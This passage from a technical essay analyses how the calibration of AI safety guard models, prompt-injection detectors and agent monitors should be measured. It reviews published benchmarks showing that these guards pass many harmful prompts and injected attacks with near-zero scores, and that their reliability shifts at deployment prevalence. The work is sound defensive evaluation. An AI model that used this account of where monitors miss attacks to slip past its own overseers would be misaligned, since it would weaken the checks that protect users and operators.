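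With three or more classes, a model can be top-label calibrated without being class-wise calibrated. Suppose a guard gives a group of messages probabilities of 0.6 for safe, 0.3 for violence and 0.1 for fraud, and the true shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The guard is top-label calibrated on these messages because its confidence in "safe" is correct, but its probabilities for violence and fraud are wrong. Class-wise calibration does guarantee top-label calibration wherever the confidence is above 0.5, since a class with more than half of the probability must be the predicted one.

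### Why grouping by the true label misleads

Take a perfectly calibrated guard that gives 90% of messages a score of 0.1 and the other 10% a score of 0.9. For 1,000 messages, the counts are:

| Harm score | Verdict | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Pass | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| 0.9 | Flag | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All | | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The guard's confidence is 0.9 for every message, and 90% of its flags and 90% of its passes are correct. But it catches only 90 of the 180 harmful messages. Grouped by true label, it is right about harmful messages 50% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.40. It is right about benign messages 98.8% of the time, so it is underconfident by 0.09.

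The guard scores 900 messages at 0.1, and 90 of them are harmful, so 0.1 is the correct score. These gaps are therefore not calibration errors, and they don't show that the guard is badly overconfident about harmful content. The guard can't lower its confidence on only the 90 harmful messages, because it can't distinguish them from the other 810.

We can work out when a calibrated guard avoids these gaps. Let $g(s)$ be the share of messages with score $s$, and pick a confidence $q$ strictly between 0.5 and 1. The messages with this confidence are the flags scored $q$ and the passes scored $1 - q$. Because the scores are calibrated, the harmful messages among them make up $q\,g(q)$ on the flagged side and $(1-q)\,g(1-q)$ on the passed side. The guard is right only about the flagged ones, so its accuracy on harmful messages is

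$$\frac{q\,g(q)}{q\,g(q) + (1-q)\,g(1-q)}$$

Setting this equal to $q$ and simplifying gives $g(q) = g(1-q)$. We get the same equation for the benign messages. So the gaps are zero at every confidence only if the distribution of scores is symmetric about 0.5, leaving aside scores of exactly 0 or 1.

This rarely happens in moderation, because half of all messages would have to be harmful. Scores distributed symmetrically around 0.5 have an average of 0.5, and the average of a calibrated score equals the prevalence of harmful messages. The table below keeps the scores at 0.1 and 0.9 and changes only how many messages receive each one. The guard is perfectly calibrated in every row.

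| Share flagged | Prevalence | Accuracy on harmful | Accuracy on benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.180 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 0.108 | 8.3% | 99.9% |

The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a badly miscalibrated guard can have no true-label gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guard with the same two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, classifies 90% of the harmful messages and 90% of the benign ones correctly. Its accuracy equals its confidence in both groups and overall, so its true-label gap and confidence ECE are both zero. But it flags 90 harmful messages and 90 benign ones, so its flags have a score of 0.9 and a precision of only 0.5. The messages it passes have a score of 0.1, but only 1.2% of them are harmful.

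### What the true label does reveal

Grouping by true label is still useful for showing whether a guard mostly misses harmful messages or mostly flags benign ones, although the result is not a measure of calibration. In the 1,000-message example, the calibrated guard makes 100 mistakes, and 90 of them are harmful messages that it passes. A guard can be perfectly calibrated on both sides of the threshold and still miss half of all harmful content. Recalibration would not help, because the scores are already calibrated. Fixing the problem takes a lower threshold or a guard that better separates harmful from benign messages.

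Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, showed how the two ways of grouping fit together. They started from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which contains everything that a test set can reveal about a forecaster (ignoring the order of the cases), and factored it in two ways:

$$P(s, Y) = P(Y \mid s)\,P(s) = P(s \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The calibration-refinement factorisation, in the middle, combines the harm rate at each score with how often the guard assigns that score. The likelihood-base rate factorisation, on the right, combines the distribution of scores among harmful and benign cases with the prevalence. Calibration depends on $P(Y \mid s)$ and true-label errors depend on $P(s \mid Y)$, so converting between them requires the prevalence. A developer can use a collection of known attacks to measure how the guard scores harmful content,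 but needs benign messages and a realistic prevalence to check whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm.

Each factorisation has its own decomposition of the Brier score. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, sets them out side by side. The calibration-refinement version is Murphy's formula. The likelihood-base rate version is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(s)}_{\text{refinement}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[s \mid Y]\bigr)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[s \mid Y] - Y)^2\bigr]}_{\text{conditional bias}}$$

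Refinement is the spread of the scores. Discrimination measures how far apart the average scores of harmful and benign cases are, and conditional bias measures how far those averages are from 1 and 0. For the calibrated guard with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the average score is 0.50 among harmful messages and 0.11 among benign ones. Its Brier score of 0.090 equals 0.058 (refinement) − 0.022 (discrimination) + 0.055 (conditional bias), up to rounding. The conditional bias is large even though the reliability term in Murphy's formula is exactly zero.

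Foulley's data on 384 Champions League football matches give a real example of this. A statistical model gave drawn matches an average draw probability of 22% and the others 20%. Judged by the true outcome, its forecasts for the drawn matches were 78 percentage points too low. But a quarter of all matches were draws and the model's average forecast was about 21%, so it was only about four points too low overall. Most of the 78 points reflect how hard it is to predict which matches will be drawn.

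### Scoring a rare class

When harmful cases are rare, the overall Brier score barely reflects how a model performs on them. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, a 2021 paper, gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of zero to every case. If one case in 100 is positive, the model's Brier score is an excellent 0.01.

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that classifiers trained on such data systematically underestimate the probability of the rare class. They proposed the stratified Brier score, which is a pair of averages, one for each true label:

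$$\text{Brier}^{+} = \text{average of } (1-s)^2 \text{ over harmful cases}, \qquad \text{Brier}^{-} = \text{average of } s^2 \text{ over benign cases}$$

The model that always answers zero gets 1 on harmful cases, the worst possible value, and 0 on benign ones.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, describe the pair as the counterpart of recall and specificity (the share of benign cases that a classifier passes). Each number is the variance of the scores within a true class plus the squared distance between their mean and the true label. They also prove that, if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, a measure in the Brier family is unaffected by prevalence exactly when it depends only on these two numbers. Precision and the overall Brier score both vary with prevalence.

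However, a high Brier score among harmful cases doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated. *Evaluating the three-level approach of the U-smile method for imbalanced binary classification* reports stratified scores for a model trained and tested with different shares of positive cases. The last column below adds the score from always predicting that share, which is a perfectly calibrated forecast.

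| Share positive | Brier, all | Brier, negatives | Brier, positives | Positives, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.017 | 0.702 | 0.810 |
| 50% | 0.209 | 0.214 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

Rarity alone can account for most of the apparent collapse on the rare class (the rise from 0.203 to 0.954), because the constant forecast shows nearly the same rise.

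Worse, correcting the scores can make the figure for the rare class go up. In the 10,000-message example, replacing each score with its true harm rate has this effect:

| Scores | Brier, harmful | Brier, benign | Brier, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.351 | 0.036 | 0.0675 |
| True harm rates | 0.453 | 0.016 | 0.0601 |

Three of the four original scores were too high. Lowering them improves the overall Brier score but increases the penalty on every harmful message that received one of them. A guard could reduce its Brier score on harmful messages to zero by scoring every message 1.

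In *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) used 36 data sets to compare a method that keeps the natural class proportions in its training data with several that rebalance them. The rebalancing methods had significantly lower Brier scores on the rare class, which agrees with a result that Wallace and Dahabreh had presented as better calibration. But reliability diagrams showed that these methods generally overestimated the probability of the rare class, while the method with natural proportions was close to the diagonal on 21 of the 36 data sets. Collell and colleagues concluded that the stratified Brier score can mislead. The diagrams are stronger evidence because they directly compare scores with observed frequencies.

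Adding the two stratified scores, as the chest x-ray paper suggests, doesn't solve the problem. The sum gives the harmful and benign classes equal weight, however rare harmful messages are. It is therefore lowest when the guard scores each group of messages at the harm rate that group would have if half of all messages were harmful. In the 10,000-message example, 3% of the messages scored 0.02 are harmful, but the sum would be lowest if the guard scored them 0.22.

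Some researchers nonetheless use this sum to measure calibration. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* does so on the grounds that a well-calibrated model gives higher probabilities to patients with the disease than to those without it. This is a property of ranking, and a badly calibrated model can still rank patients perfectly.

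## What do measurements of guard models show on each side?

Researchers have published many calibration figures for guard models, but hardly any are split by verdict. Most pool flags with passes, and the others group cases by true label. We can still use published error rates to estimate how often each verdict is right, and sometimes how far off its scores are. On balanced test sets, dedicated guards are usually right when they flag something, but between a tenth and a third of what they pass is harmful. General-purpose chat models used as moderators vary more, and one is wrong about nearly half of its flags.

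Liu and colleagues ran the first broad audit, of nine guards on twelve data sets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Most of the guards were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90% on a test set where their ECE was 20% to 29%.

### Test sets with only one kind of case

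Two of the seven prompt sets in that audit, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and HarmBench (239), contain no safe prompts. On such a set, a prediction is correct only when the guard flags the prompt, so the accuracy in each confidence bin is the share of prompts flagged. The ECE then measures error conditional on the true label, which can be large even for a perfectly calibrated guard.

This helps explain why Llama Guard has an ECE of 68.1% on HarmBench prompts but 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 31% of the prompts are harmful. If Llama Guard was overconfident in every bin, an ECE of 68.1% means it flagged at most 32% of the HarmBench prompts. That is a serious failure to detect harm, but we can't infer from it how often the prompts Llama Guard passes in mixed traffic are harmful. HarmBench also includes requests for copyrighted text, which some guards' policies may not cover.

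Leaving out the two all-harmful sets changes the ranking:

| Guard | ECE, all seven prompt sets | ECE, five mixed sets | ECE, HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 8.8% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive version | 22.0% | 15.5% | 59.4% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 22.7% | 19.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 30.3% |
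| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 68.1% |

The permissive Aegis Guard moves from third place to first, and the gap between the best and worst guards shrinks from 14 percentage points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in calibration between these guards reflected how much harmful content they catch.

On test sets where every prompt is harmful, a guard can also get a low ECE by scoring everything as harmful. A guard that gave every prompt a harm score of 1 would have an ECE of zero on HarmBench but 69% on the OpenAI set. One correction that Liu and colleagues tried moves WildGuard's scores toward 1. It cut the ECE to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1% on HarmBench, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI set.

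The same problem may affect Liu and colleagues' results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The six guards that classify prompts had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3% on these prompts. All nine guards had ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8% on the chatbots' replies to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the replies do. But the attack prompts all try to elicit harmful content, while more than half of the replies in a closely related set are safe, so some of the difference in ECE may come from the different proportions of harmful cases.

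The guards' calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the reply. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. These groups contain only 69 and 45 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be noise alone.

One of the seven benchmarks Lek and colleagues use is the opposite kind of set. It contains only the harmless prompts from PHTest, a collection of innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, so every flag is a false alarm. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an ECE of 0.235 on this set, compared with 0.032 on a mixed set of replies. Llama Guard 3 does well on it because it rarely flags harmless prompts. Without PHTest, it drops from second to fifth of the thirteen guards on average ECE.

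### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose models with dedicated guards on the same items. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing data sets, with harmful and benign items in roughly equal numbers. The items include prompts, replies, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about social groups. Two language models relabelled a sample of 150 items without seeing the original labels, and both agreed closely with those labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

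Each general-purpose model had to choose between option A, which flags the item, and option B, which doesn't. The harm score is the rescaled probability for A, as with a guard's two label words. For six such models, Hu reports these results:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
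| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

The paper labels the last two columns "flag" and "not flag", but they group items by their true label, not by the model's verdict.

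These ECEs also add little information beyond the error rates. The models are nearly certain about most items, and when confidence is close to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy among harmful items is close to the miss rate. On harmful items, for example, Gemma has a miss rate of 7.5% and an ECE of 0.073. On benign items, it has a false positive rate of 27.2% and an ECE of 0.264. OLMo is less certain, so its ECE on harmful items is well below its miss rate.

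Llama-3.1-8B flags 92% of harmful items and 85% of benign ones, so its flags barely help distinguish the two, even though its ECE on harmful content is only 0.030. OLMo has the lowest overall ECE of the five models that Hu ranks, but it misses more than half of the harmful items. Hu's ranking excludes Qwen2.5-32B because it ran at mixed numerical precision.

### From error rates to verdicts

Half of the items are harmful, so the false-alarm and miss rates are enough to calculate how often each verdict is right:

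$$\text{precision} = \frac{1 - \text{miss}}{(1 - \text{miss}) + \text{false alarm}}, \qquad \text{false omission rate} = \frac{\text{miss}}{\text{miss} + (1 - \text{false alarm})}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, precision is 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.848), or 0.52. The table gives the results for all six models and for the four guards that Hu tested.

| Model | Share flagged | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
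| *General-purpose models* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| *Dedicated guards* | | | |
| WildGuard | 51% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Aegis Guard | 51% | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35% | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27% | 0.93 | 0.34 |

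These figures are approximate because they use error rates averaged over the data sets. The guards' averages also leave out the set on immoral acts, which the guards' policies don't cover. Hu has released every model's verdict and confidence for every item, so anyone could calculate the exact figures, including a separate ECE for flags and passes.

The true-label figures would not have predicted these results well. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the lowest ECE on harmful items but also by far the lowest precision. OLMo has the highest ECE on harmful items, but its precision is 82%.

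Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma flag cautiously, so their flags are very precise, but many of the items they pass are harmful. Some of this comes from differences between the guards' policies and those of the test sets. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers fourteen. WildGuard and Aegis Guard look more balanced, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. On sets without known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

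Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, found that other guards also flag sparingly. They ran 14 guards on 79,331 prompts, 55% of them harmful. Precision was 0.79 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. The reported precision and recall imply that 47% of the prompts Llama Guard 4 passed were harmful, as were 49% of those GPT-OSS Safeguard passed, compared with 55% of all prompts. These calculations don't use the paper's confusion matrices, which don't match its own precision figures for most of the guards.

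### How far off are the scores?

A calibration check needs the average harm score for each verdict as well as precision and the false omission rate. Hu doesn't publish those averages, but the other figures put limits on them.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B that is 0.536 + 0.368 = 0.904. This overall average combines the flags, which are 88.6% of the items, with the passes, which are the other 11.4%:

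$$0.904 = 0.886 \times c_{\text{flag}} + 0.114 \times c_{\text{pass}}$$

Confidence in a two-way choice is always between 0.5 and 1. Using those limits as the average confidence of the passes gives an average of 0.89 to 0.96 for the flags. A flag's confidence is its harm score, so the flags have an average harm score of at least 0.89 but a precision of 0.52.

The same calculation for other models gives these ranges:

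| Model | Verdict | Average harm score | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flag | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Pass | 0.08 to 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pass | 0 to 0.06 | 0.27 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Pass | 0 to 0.13 | 0.34 |
| WildGuard | Flag | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.87 |
| WildGuard | Pass | 0 to 0.06 | 0.11 |

The table leaves out verdicts whose range is too wide to be useful, such as passes by Llama-3.1-8B. It also leaves out Aegis Guard because Liu and colleagues found that this model was not generally overconfident.

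For Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, the scores of passed items are too low by about 20 percentage points or more. Errors in this direction are more dangerous because an operator would see scores near zero and have no reason to check the items. The estimates for guards are rougher than those for general-purpose models because Hu averaged the guards' ECEs over sets of about 200 items, and ECE tends to be too high on small samples. The true average confidence would therefore be a little lower than assumed here, and the gaps somewhat smaller.

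Two of Hu's results can be split by predicted label with almost no assumptions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged every item in the set of immoral acts, so its ECE of 0.470 on that set is the ECE of its flags. On BeaverTails, OLMo passed about 93% of items, and half of those it passed were harmful. Its ECE there was 0.446, nearly all of it from passes.

In Hu's tests, fitting a single temperature to each general-purpose model reduced its overall ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This didn't change any verdicts, so the precision and false omission rates above would stay the same.

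### What moves the errors from one side to the other

A small change to the prompt can change which verdict is less reliable. Hu swapped the two answer options for four models on three data sets, so that A meant "don't flag" and B meant "flag". In four of the twelve combinations, the swap changed whether the model's false-alarm rate or its miss rate was higher. All four involved Gemma or OLMo.

OLMo changed most on the set of immoral acts. Before the swap, it flagged 3% of benign items and missed 80% of harmful ones. With equal numbers of benign and harmful items, that gives a precision of 0.87 and a false omission rate of 0.45. After the swap, it flagged 73% of benign items and missed 2% of harmful ones, for a precision of 0.57 and a false omission rate of 0.07. A calibration figure for one verdict therefore applies to a particular model and prompt. Rewording the policy had less effect,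 changing which of the two error rates was higher in only one of the twelve combinations.

When guards check replies, their verdicts can also depend on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with both a safe prompt and a harmful one, which should not have changed the verdict on the reply. With the harmful prompt, Qwen3Guard's flag rate rose by 42 percentage points, WildGuard's by 31, Llama Guard 3's by 21 and LLaDA-Guard's by only 6. The rates for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies, barely changed.

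Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the reply with a blank space. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after a harmful one. A guard with this weakness will tend to flag safe replies to harmful requests, such as refusals, so the precision of its flags will depend on how often the chatbot gives such replies.

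The labels matter as well. Most of the prompts used by Harsh and colleagues came with an automatic toxicity score, and they counted a prompt as harmful if its score was above 0.5. They then tried other cutoffs while leaving the guards' verdicts unchanged. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the effect was enormous:

| Toxicity cutoff for "harmful" | Prevalence | Precision | False omission rate |
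|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The guard flagged the same two thirds of the prompts in every row. With the loosest definition of harm, nearly all of its flags are right and most of its passes are wrong. With the strictest definition, most of its flags are wrong and nearly all of its passes are right. Calibration on both sides would change just as much, because the guard's scores also stay the same. This benchmark used these toxicity scores to label all its safe prompts, so its precision figures are less trustworthy than figures based on human labels.

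Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues normally counted as a flag. They reported the results both ways, and the difference between them reveals how often each of the three answers goes with harm at the cutoff of 0.5:

| Qwen3Guard's answer | Share of prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 29% | 89% |
| Controversial | 38% | 53% |
| Safe | 33% | 26% |

The flagged items therefore consist of one group that is mostly harmful and a larger group that is about half harmful. Their combined precision of 0.69 is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

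### Prompt-injection detectors

Some guards detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in text it will read, such as an email. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three of these detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas chose the threshold at which each detector flagged 1% of the benign prompts in a standard set, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack. The thresholds were extremely low, between 0.004 and 0.028.

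In the main result, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 over all documents but 0.907 over those with scams or misinformation inserted into them. Biswas concludes that the ordinary ECE hides a severe calibration failure, because rare attacks contribute little to an average over all documents.

The 0.907 figure conditions on the true label, so it doesn't measure calibration. It means that the attacks had an average score of 0.093, including the 78% that the detector caught. The ECE of 0.062 isn't reassuring either, because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, and a detector that scored every document zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

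Biswas also measured the detectors' average confidence on the attacks they missed, which was always between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly a result of the low thresholds. With a threshold of 0.004, any text that passes scores below 0.004, so confidence in a miss can't be lower than 0.996. The missed attacks did score well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average.

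The low thresholds have a useful consequence, because they tell us almost exactly what score a passed text received. Combining this with Biswas's counts gives a calibration check by verdict for the larger Prompt-Guard-2:

| Test set | Attacks in set | Flags that are attacks | Passes that are attacks | Score of every pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 40% | 97% | 26% | below 0.004 |
| Jailbreaks | 50% | 86% | 1.2% | below 0.004 |
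| Scams and misinformation in documents | 7% | 29% | 1.9% | below 0.004 |
| Instructions that hijack the task | 16% | 29% | 14% | below 0.004 |

Passed prompts had the worst result on direct attacks, the set that Biswas used to choose the threshold. A quarter of the passed prompts there were attacks, although their scores implied fewer than 1 in 250. On scams and misinformation, where the true-label error was 0.907, fewer than 1 in 50 passed prompts were attacks. Attacks were much rarer in that set overall, and this share was still about five times what the scores implied.

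Scores for flagged inputs were also too low. The attacks that Prompt-Guard-2 caught in the scam and misinformation documents scored only about 0.12 on average, so the usual confidence formula would count most of these flags as confident passes.

ProtectAI-v2 did worse on the documents. In the scam and misinformation set, 6% of the documents it flagged contained attacks, compared with 8% of those it passed. In the hijacking set, the figures were 13% and 18%. A flag was therefore weak evidence that a document was safe, and no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order could fix that.

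Biswas also used an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector, and it had a different problem. It scored a random hijacking attack higher than a random benign document 91% of the time, but it missed 80% of the attacks because the fixed threshold was too high.

### Probes and agent monitors

Liu and colleagues, Lek and colleagues, Hu and Biswas all publish calibration errors for guard models, but none reports separate figures for flags and passes. There is even less evidence on other kinds of monitor.

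An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state instead of its output. Probes can be very well calibrated overall. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two probes that detect AI-written text had ECEs of at most 0.010 on four kinds of writing. But detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting harm, and these ECEs pool both predicted labels.

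*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) comes closer to splitting calibration by predicted label. It compares a probe's score with a language model's stated probability as estimates of whether the model's forecast will prove correct. The probe had an ECE of 0.044 and the stated probability had 0.093, although both ranked the forecasts about equally well. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and much too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. With a threshold of 0.5, almost all the calibration error would be above the threshold, and the overall ECE would understate the error there. Whether probes for harmful content show a similar pattern is an open question.

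*UniGuard* (2026) tests whether the confidence of a guard that monitors AI agents carries over to new settings. The guard decides a case automatically only if its confidence is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would decide at least 80% of the cases in a development set. On three unfamiliar benchmarks of agent behaviour and custom policies, a version trained with a calibration penalty decided 73% to 78% of cases, while a version trained without it decided only 34% to 42%. The penalty kept the guard's confidence more stable, but the share of cases decided doesn't show whether the confident flags were as reliable as the confident passes.

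## Do calibration figures from a benchmark hold in deployment?

About half the cases in a typical guard benchmark are harmful, while in live traffic the share may be only a few percent. This difference alone makes a guard's flags much less reliable and its passes more reliable. If the content also changes, for example because attackers find new phrasings, the passes can become less reliable too, and an operator who reviews only flagged cases won't notice.

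### How prevalence changes the odds

Suppose that only the prevalence changes. Harmful messages get the same spread of scores as before, and so do benign ones. Statisticians call this label shift. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence on the benchmark. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at a score $s$ are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s)}{P(Y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

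The first fraction on the right describes how the guard scores each kind of message, so it stays the same. Moving to live traffic with prevalence $\pi'$ therefore multiplies the odds at every score by one factor:

$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the scores were calibrated on the benchmark, the harm rate at score $s$ in live traffic is $ks/(ks + 1 - s)$. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives an equivalent formula, which lenders use to adapt loan default probabilities to a new set of borrowers.

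For a move from 50% prevalence to 1%, $k$ is 1/99:

| Harm score | Odds of harm at 50% prevalence | Odds at 1% | Harm rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.091 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.11% |

Every score is now too high, so the flags are overconfident and the passes are safer than stated. The gap is 82 percentage points at a score of 0.9 and 10 points at 0.1, but on a log-odds scale the shift is the same at every score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that if scores were slightly wrong to begin with, their log-odds error is as large after the correction as before, although their error in probability may grow or shrink.

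The usual ECE, computed on confidence, can fail to reveal the problem. The guard described earlier scores every message 0.9 or 0.1 and classifies 90% of harmful and 90% of benign messages correctly, so its confidence ECE is zero at any prevalence. Its scores are calibrated at 50% prevalence, but at 1% only one in twelve flagged messages is harmful.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the original data needs correction for label shift. In its experiment, correcting with an estimate of the shift worked almost as well as using the true values, and both gave nearly perfect calibration.

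### Precision at low prevalence

The same factor applies to verdicts, because a verdict depends only on the score. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 52% at 50% prevalence, or odds of about 1.09. At 5% prevalence, the odds are 19 times lower, so precision falls to about 5%. The table repeats this calculation for several of the models Hu tested.

| Model | Precision at 50% | at 5% | at 1% | False omission rate at 50% | at 5% | at 1% |
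|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 5% | 1% | 34% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77% | 15% | 3% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82% | 20% | 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| WildGuard | 87% | 26% | 6% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 93% | 41% | 12% | 27% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

When 5% of all messages are harmful, a message that Llama-3.1-8B flags is about as likely to be harmful as any other message. Of the messages OLMo passes, 3.1% are harmful, which is only modestly below 5%.

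Prevalence also changes which model is best. Hu adds the false alarm and miss rates, weighted by how common harmless and harmful content are, and finds that OLMo has the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of content is harmful. But if both errors are equally bad, OLMo's weighted error at 5% prevalence is 0.12, while that of a system that never flags anything is 0.05. OLMo ranks first only because Hu's comparison does not include such a system.

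*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data with different shares of positive cases. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 on the two pools where 100% and 82% of cases were positive, but was only 0.183 on the third, where 10.5% were positive. Using the average to predict precision on the third pool would have overstated it by 422%. Bayes' rule predicted 0.177, which was 3.3% too low.

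Guards show a similar drop on real traffic. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish chatbot users. Human annotators judged each flagged prompt under the policy of the guard that flagged it. Precision ranged from 78% for one of the paper's own models to 8% for the smallest Llama Guard 3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 14% (44 of the 323 prompts it flagged were harmful), compared with 95% on the English benchmark in its model card.

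Benchmark rankings don't hold in deployment either. *Baszta* (2026), which presents another Polish classifier, points out that guards that have broad policies and flag a lot do well on test sets that are 44% or 100% harmful, but have low precision on real traffic.

Some types of harm are more common than others, so a guard with several categories needs a separate factor for each. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplied chatbots' failure rates on a benchmark by how often each type of request appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The chatbots refused sexual and violent requests about equally often on the benchmark. After the adjustment, failures on sexual requests were about ten times as frequent as failures on violent ones, because users make sexual requests far more often.

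### When the correction fails

To use the correction, an operator needs to know the live prevalence. If the guard's error rates haven't changed, they can work it out from the share of cases that the guard flags:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this 1978 formula for language models that grade answers. In the paper's simulations, the formula stayed unbiased when prevalence differed between the labelled and new data, while methods that carried over the equivalents of precision and the false omission rate became biased. However, the formula is imprecise for weak classifiers. Llama-3.1-8B flags harmful items only 7.5 percentage points more often than benign ones, so an error of one point in its flag rate moves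 the estimated prevalence by about 13 points.

Knowing the new prevalence isn't enough to correct the scores because, as Tasche points out, many adjustments can make the average score match it. In the two-score example above, multiplying every score by 0.054 brings the average down to 1%, but it turns 0.9 into 0.048 and 0.1 into 0.0054, while the true harm rates are 0.083 and 0.0011. The odds correction gets both right only because the distribution of scores is unchanged among harmful messages and among benign ones.

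That condition often fails. In the Polish test, prevalence explains only part of Llama Guard 3's drop in precision. If the guard had kept the error rates in its model card, its precision would have been about 27%, not 14%. The rest came from extra false alarms, because the guard flagged about 9% of benign cases instead of 4%. The benign cases had also changed, from English replies to Polish prompts.

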